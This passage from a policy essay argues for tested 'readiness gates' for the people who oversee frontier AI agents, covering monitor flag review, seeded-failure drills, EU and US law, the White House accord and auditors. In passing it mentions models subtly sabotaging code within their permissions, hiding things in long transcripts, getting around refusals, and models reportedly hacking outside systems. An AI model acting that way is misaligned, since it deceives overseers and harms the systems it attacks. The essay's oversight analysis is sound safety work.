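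A month later the team passes, but an outsider finds a way to get around the model's refusals. The safeguard limit drops to internal use until the company fixes the problem, even though the overseers are rated stage 5.

### If machines do most of the watching

People see very little of what AI monitors flag. At Anthropic, they read roughly one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. It might therefore seem more sensible to test the monitors thoroughly and not test the people.

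The share of the work that people do is a poor guide to how much they matter. Suppose software automatically stops 90 of every 100 dangerous actions and leaves ten for people. Overseers who catch nine of those ten instead of five reduce the number that get through from five to one, although software still makes at least nine tenths of the stops. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert as intended, but the staff who investigated let the run continue.

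The objection is partly right, because a gate shouldn't reward a company for keeping people in jobs that software does better. A full drill measures whether the company stopped the agent in time, regardless of whether a person or a program did it. A heavily automated company could reach stage 4 with a small team if it can tell when the automation has failed and decide when a halted run may restart.

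### If models change faster than certificates

In November 2026, METR reported that the length of software tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would slightly more than triple in six months, the ladder's limit on a stage 3 rating, and grow about a hundredfold over the 24 months of a reactor operator's requalification program.

Task length is only an indirect measure of how hard a model is to oversee, but longer tasks produce longer transcripts, with more places to hide something. A two-year rating would therefore be nearly useless, so the ladder cancels stage 3 when a new model arrives, regardless of the date on the certificate.

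Whether companies can retest often enough depends on how long a test takes. If five reviewers split 181 planted failures and 181 harmless cases, and spent 10.8 minutes on each case, the pace assumed earlier for flagged transcripts, each reviewer would need about 13 hours, or two working days. That would easily have fitted into the almost four weeks between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its general release.

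Writing the cases would take longer, since someone first has to find out how the new model misbehaves. If a company released a new model every month, its overseers might spend much of their time taking tests. It would then make sense to release models less often, though the company could have commercial reasons not to.

### If no reviewer is good enough

Vaccaro and colleagues found that when an AI was better at a task than people were, people working with it did worse than the AI alone. Extrapolated to more capable models, this result suggests that at some point no amount of training may enable a person to judge a model's work.

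It helps to separate judging whether work is correct from judging whether an agent stayed within its limits. A reviewer who can't follow a new browser attack can still see that the agent contacted an address outside the test. Companies can design limits so that breaking them is obvious.

AI companies can also take some decisions away from people. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) describes how some aircraft makers use "hard automation", which can override the pilot to prevent human error, while others let the pilot overrule the machine. An AI company could likewise prevent a single responder from cancelling an automatic halt, so that a responder who has misunderstood an alert can't switch off the protection.

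Neither idea works for a model that subtly sabotages code while staying within its permissions. If the best available reviewers miss most such sabotage in tests, they fail stage 3, and a Critical model stays in sealed tests. That would be expensive, and managers would be tempted to make the reviewers' test easier, but a company doesn't have a good case for letting a model write its code if it can't tell whether the model is sabotaging it.

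### If the check gives false assurance

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, surveyed policies that require human oversight and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argued that requiring a human check can make things worse, because officials feel safe adopting a flawed algorithm if somebody is supposedly watching it, and when it fails, that person is blamed instead of whoever chose the system.

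Laux adds that, according to earlier research, people initially trust an AI system more when they hear a human is in the loop. If the human isn't effective, that extra trust is misplaced. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, makes a similar complaint: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

Green's argument is a strong one against requiring a human check without testing it, but it supports testing. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, which is roughly a readiness gate.

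A gate could itself give false assurance, because a customer reassured by "Stage 4" may not ask which kinds of failure the test left out. Publishing the miss rate, the number of cases and the types of failure tested would help, although few customers will read them. Laux's general advice is to design institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail, for example by giving them mandates that expire and having several people decide together.

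### If competition produces waivers

Managers will want a waiver when a rival has just released a similar model and a single failed drill is keeping their own team from passing the gate. Defense officials let Future Combat Systems pass its gate while most of its technologies were immature, even though they weren't racing a competitor to market. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

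Companies don't always give in to this pressure. OpenAI paused work on Astra in August, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, but both pauses were voluntary.

A rule that allowed no waivers would probably be abandoned in the first emergency. If a serious flaw in widely used software became public, for instance, there might be a good reason to give defenders a new model before the team finished its drills. It would be better to allow waivers but make them uncomfortable to approve. Each waiver could name its approver and the test the team had failed, become public within days and expire after two weeks. The board could also require approval from somebody whose pay doesn't depend on the release.

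Congress ended the need for waivers on immature weapons technology by dropping the maturity standard. An AI company could similarly report no waivers by turning its readiness gate into a factor that managers "take into account".

### What European law requires of people

The clearest legal requirement for competent overseers is Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act. As quoted in the European Commission's *Article 26*, it requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows the same wording in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, so that year's amendments did not change it.

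Companies that build high-risk systems have a matching duty under Article 14 to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Andrews explains that for biometric identification, two people must verify a result before anyone acts on it.

These duties would do little to support a readiness gate at OpenAI or Anthropic, at least for now. They apply to high-risk systems, which the act defines largely by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as sorting job applications, scoring people for credit and assisting in surgery. The duties would not normally cover a developer watching its own agents in a cyber evaluation.

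The duties also haven't started. According to the European Union's *Article 26*, they start on December 2, 2027, for uses listed in one annex of the act, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products covered by another annex.

When they do start, "necessary competence" may mean very little. Laux noted in 2023 that the draft act did not say which qualifications or certificates an overseer needs, and the final wording doesn't either. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, has published a warning that companies asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organization chart and assume that is enough. Such a chart might meet some of the requirements for stage 1.

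Technical standards could supply the missing detail. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards that include procedures for human oversight. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. Somebody could still propose that the standard on oversight include a test with planted failures.

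Meanwhile, the EU has weakened a broader duty. Article 4 of the AI Act used to require companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, requires companies only to support staff in developing AI literacy, and they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies its new wording in the preamble on the grounds that the old duty didn't suit every kind of company and was a burden, particularly for small ones. That seems fair for a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer email, but it is a weak reason for excusing a company that runs thousands of hacking agents. The new wording applies to both.

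Frontier models fall mainly under a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code's safety and security chapter, companies should assign responsibility for managing serious risks and give the people responsible enough staff, money and information. This is closer than Article 26 to what an overseer gate needs, because it applies to developers. But "enough staff" is a measure of resources, and the code doesn't set a miss rate for reviewers or a time limit for stopping an agent.

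### State laws and an international standard

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company responds to critical safety incidents and how its internal governance ensures that staff carry out the company's promises. The law doesn't require any particular training, staffing or testing of overseers.

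However, SB 53 also requires a company to comply with its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic wrote into its framework that reviewers must pass a seeded test before each release, California could penalize it for skipping the test. This may be the easiest way to make a readiness gate legally binding in the United States, since it needs no new law. But a company can rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the change and a justification. The penalties might also lead a company to promise less.

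New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, takes a broadly similar approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

Reporting deadlines put some pressure on incident responders, but they run from when a company learns of an incident, so they don't penalize slow detection. A team that takes three months to notice a break-in can still meet the deadline by reporting it the next day, even though a team that notices within an hour would miss it by investigating for three weeks before reporting.

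The international standard ISO/IEC 42105 gives guidance on human oversight of AI systems. It can help a company decide what its overseers should do, but an auditor can't fail a company for ignoring guidance, so a readiness gate would need its own pass marks.

### The White House accord

The most immediate opportunity is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

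*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive called it only "a start".

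None of the accord's four layers specifies how competent a company's staff must be, but the wording would allow a test of overseers. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the second layer, which requires an internal team to ensure that "all of the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The outside auditor assesses the same thing. Where people read the flags, monitoring operates as intended only if they catch real failures, so an auditor could fairly ask for their miss rate.

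On December 3 the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

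The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that says the team and the auditor are there "to monitor model safety". Read strictly, that is a narrower job than the one in the accord, because an auditor could monitor a model without checking whether the company's staff respond to its alerts, but the wording may just be loose. Nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover either, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site Semafor.

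A team that exists on December 31 may not yet be able to do anything useful. Four weeks is enough time to name people, give them authority and check that their accounts work, which is roughly stage 1. The January standards could then commit each company to measuring its reviewers' miss rate and running one unannounced drill a quarter. Companies could make this modest commitment without waiting for the government to define anything.

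### Who audits the auditors?

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' security and AI controls. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that the accord leaves a critical gap because it doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise even if one had a thorough audit and the other a superficial one.

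Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so it would probably gain business if the accord required accreditation, as Desai's article discloses. Her criticism is still right. GAO expects the people who assess a weapon's technology to sign statements of independence, and the published accord has nothing comparable.

Desai's best example is a firm that helps design a company's controls and later reviews them. Similarly, if the same consultants trained the overseers and wrote the seeded cases, the overseers would probably do well on those cases, because they would have learned to spot exactly the failures the consultants had thought of.

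She asks for minimum qualifications for auditors but not for the staff they audit. An auditor could follow all of her advice and produce an independent, well-documented report on whether the company had an incident response plan, without finding out whether anyone could carry it out.

Desai also mentions a promising new service from AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents. The service combines an established type of security audit with technical tests of AI agents, and repeats the tests every quarter. Quarterly testing would roughly keep pace with METR's doubling time. The tests cover agents, but auditors could presumably test a company's responders on the same schedule.

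### Who could hold the gate shut?

The company is in the best position to run the tests. It has the transcripts, the tools and the people, and it can stop a release the same afternoon. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, though no one outside the company required it. But the company loses the most money from a delay, so whoever is responsible for the launch shouldn't decide whether it goes ahead. The accord's board committee would be a better choice if its members saw the raw results and had the power to block a release. As the accord stands, the committee oversees the teams and receives their reports.

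An auditor can find out whether the company is telling the truth, especially if the auditor can read alert logs and call unannounced drills. But an auditor whom the company pays and can replace has a reason to go easy on it. This would be less of a problem if the board committee appointed the auditor for a fixed term, and even less of one if somebody outside the company made the choice. Even an independent auditor can only report that a team failed, not enforce the gate.

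An insurer, unlike an auditor, loses money if the rating is wrong. It could charge more to cover a company whose overseers had reached only stage 2, or refuse to cover a Critical model. This might work for incidents like the break-ins of 2026, where the victims' costs are probably modest and more cases will accumulate. It works badly for catastrophes. If a policy pays at most $500 million and an accident could cost $50 billion, the insurer would bear only the first 1% of the loss. Insurers also don't yet have data on whether better overseers lead to smaller claims, and a large AI company could go without insurance.

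Only a regulator can refuse permission when a company objects. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for reactor operators, but no American agency has similar power over the people who oversee AI models. In October, the White House task force told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the accord it oversees is voluntary.

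Europe's AI Office has enforcement powers, mainly over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and appoint independent auditors. The office can also impose fines, as well as daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that won't cooperate. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that would be up to €5 million a day.

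The AI Office has no rule about overseers that it could enforce against a model's developer. However, a company under investigation can offer commitments, which the office can make binding. After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, the office might accept a commitment to test responders before each release, if it addressed a suspected breach of the act. The commitment would cover only that company, and only after something had gone wrong.

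Regulators are also slow. When a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate a company, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act. By METR's estimate, the length of task that models can complete would more than double in that time. A regulator could hardly approve every new rating in time, so it should instead require the tests, audit some of them without notice, and keep the power to close the gate when a company's results turn out to be false.
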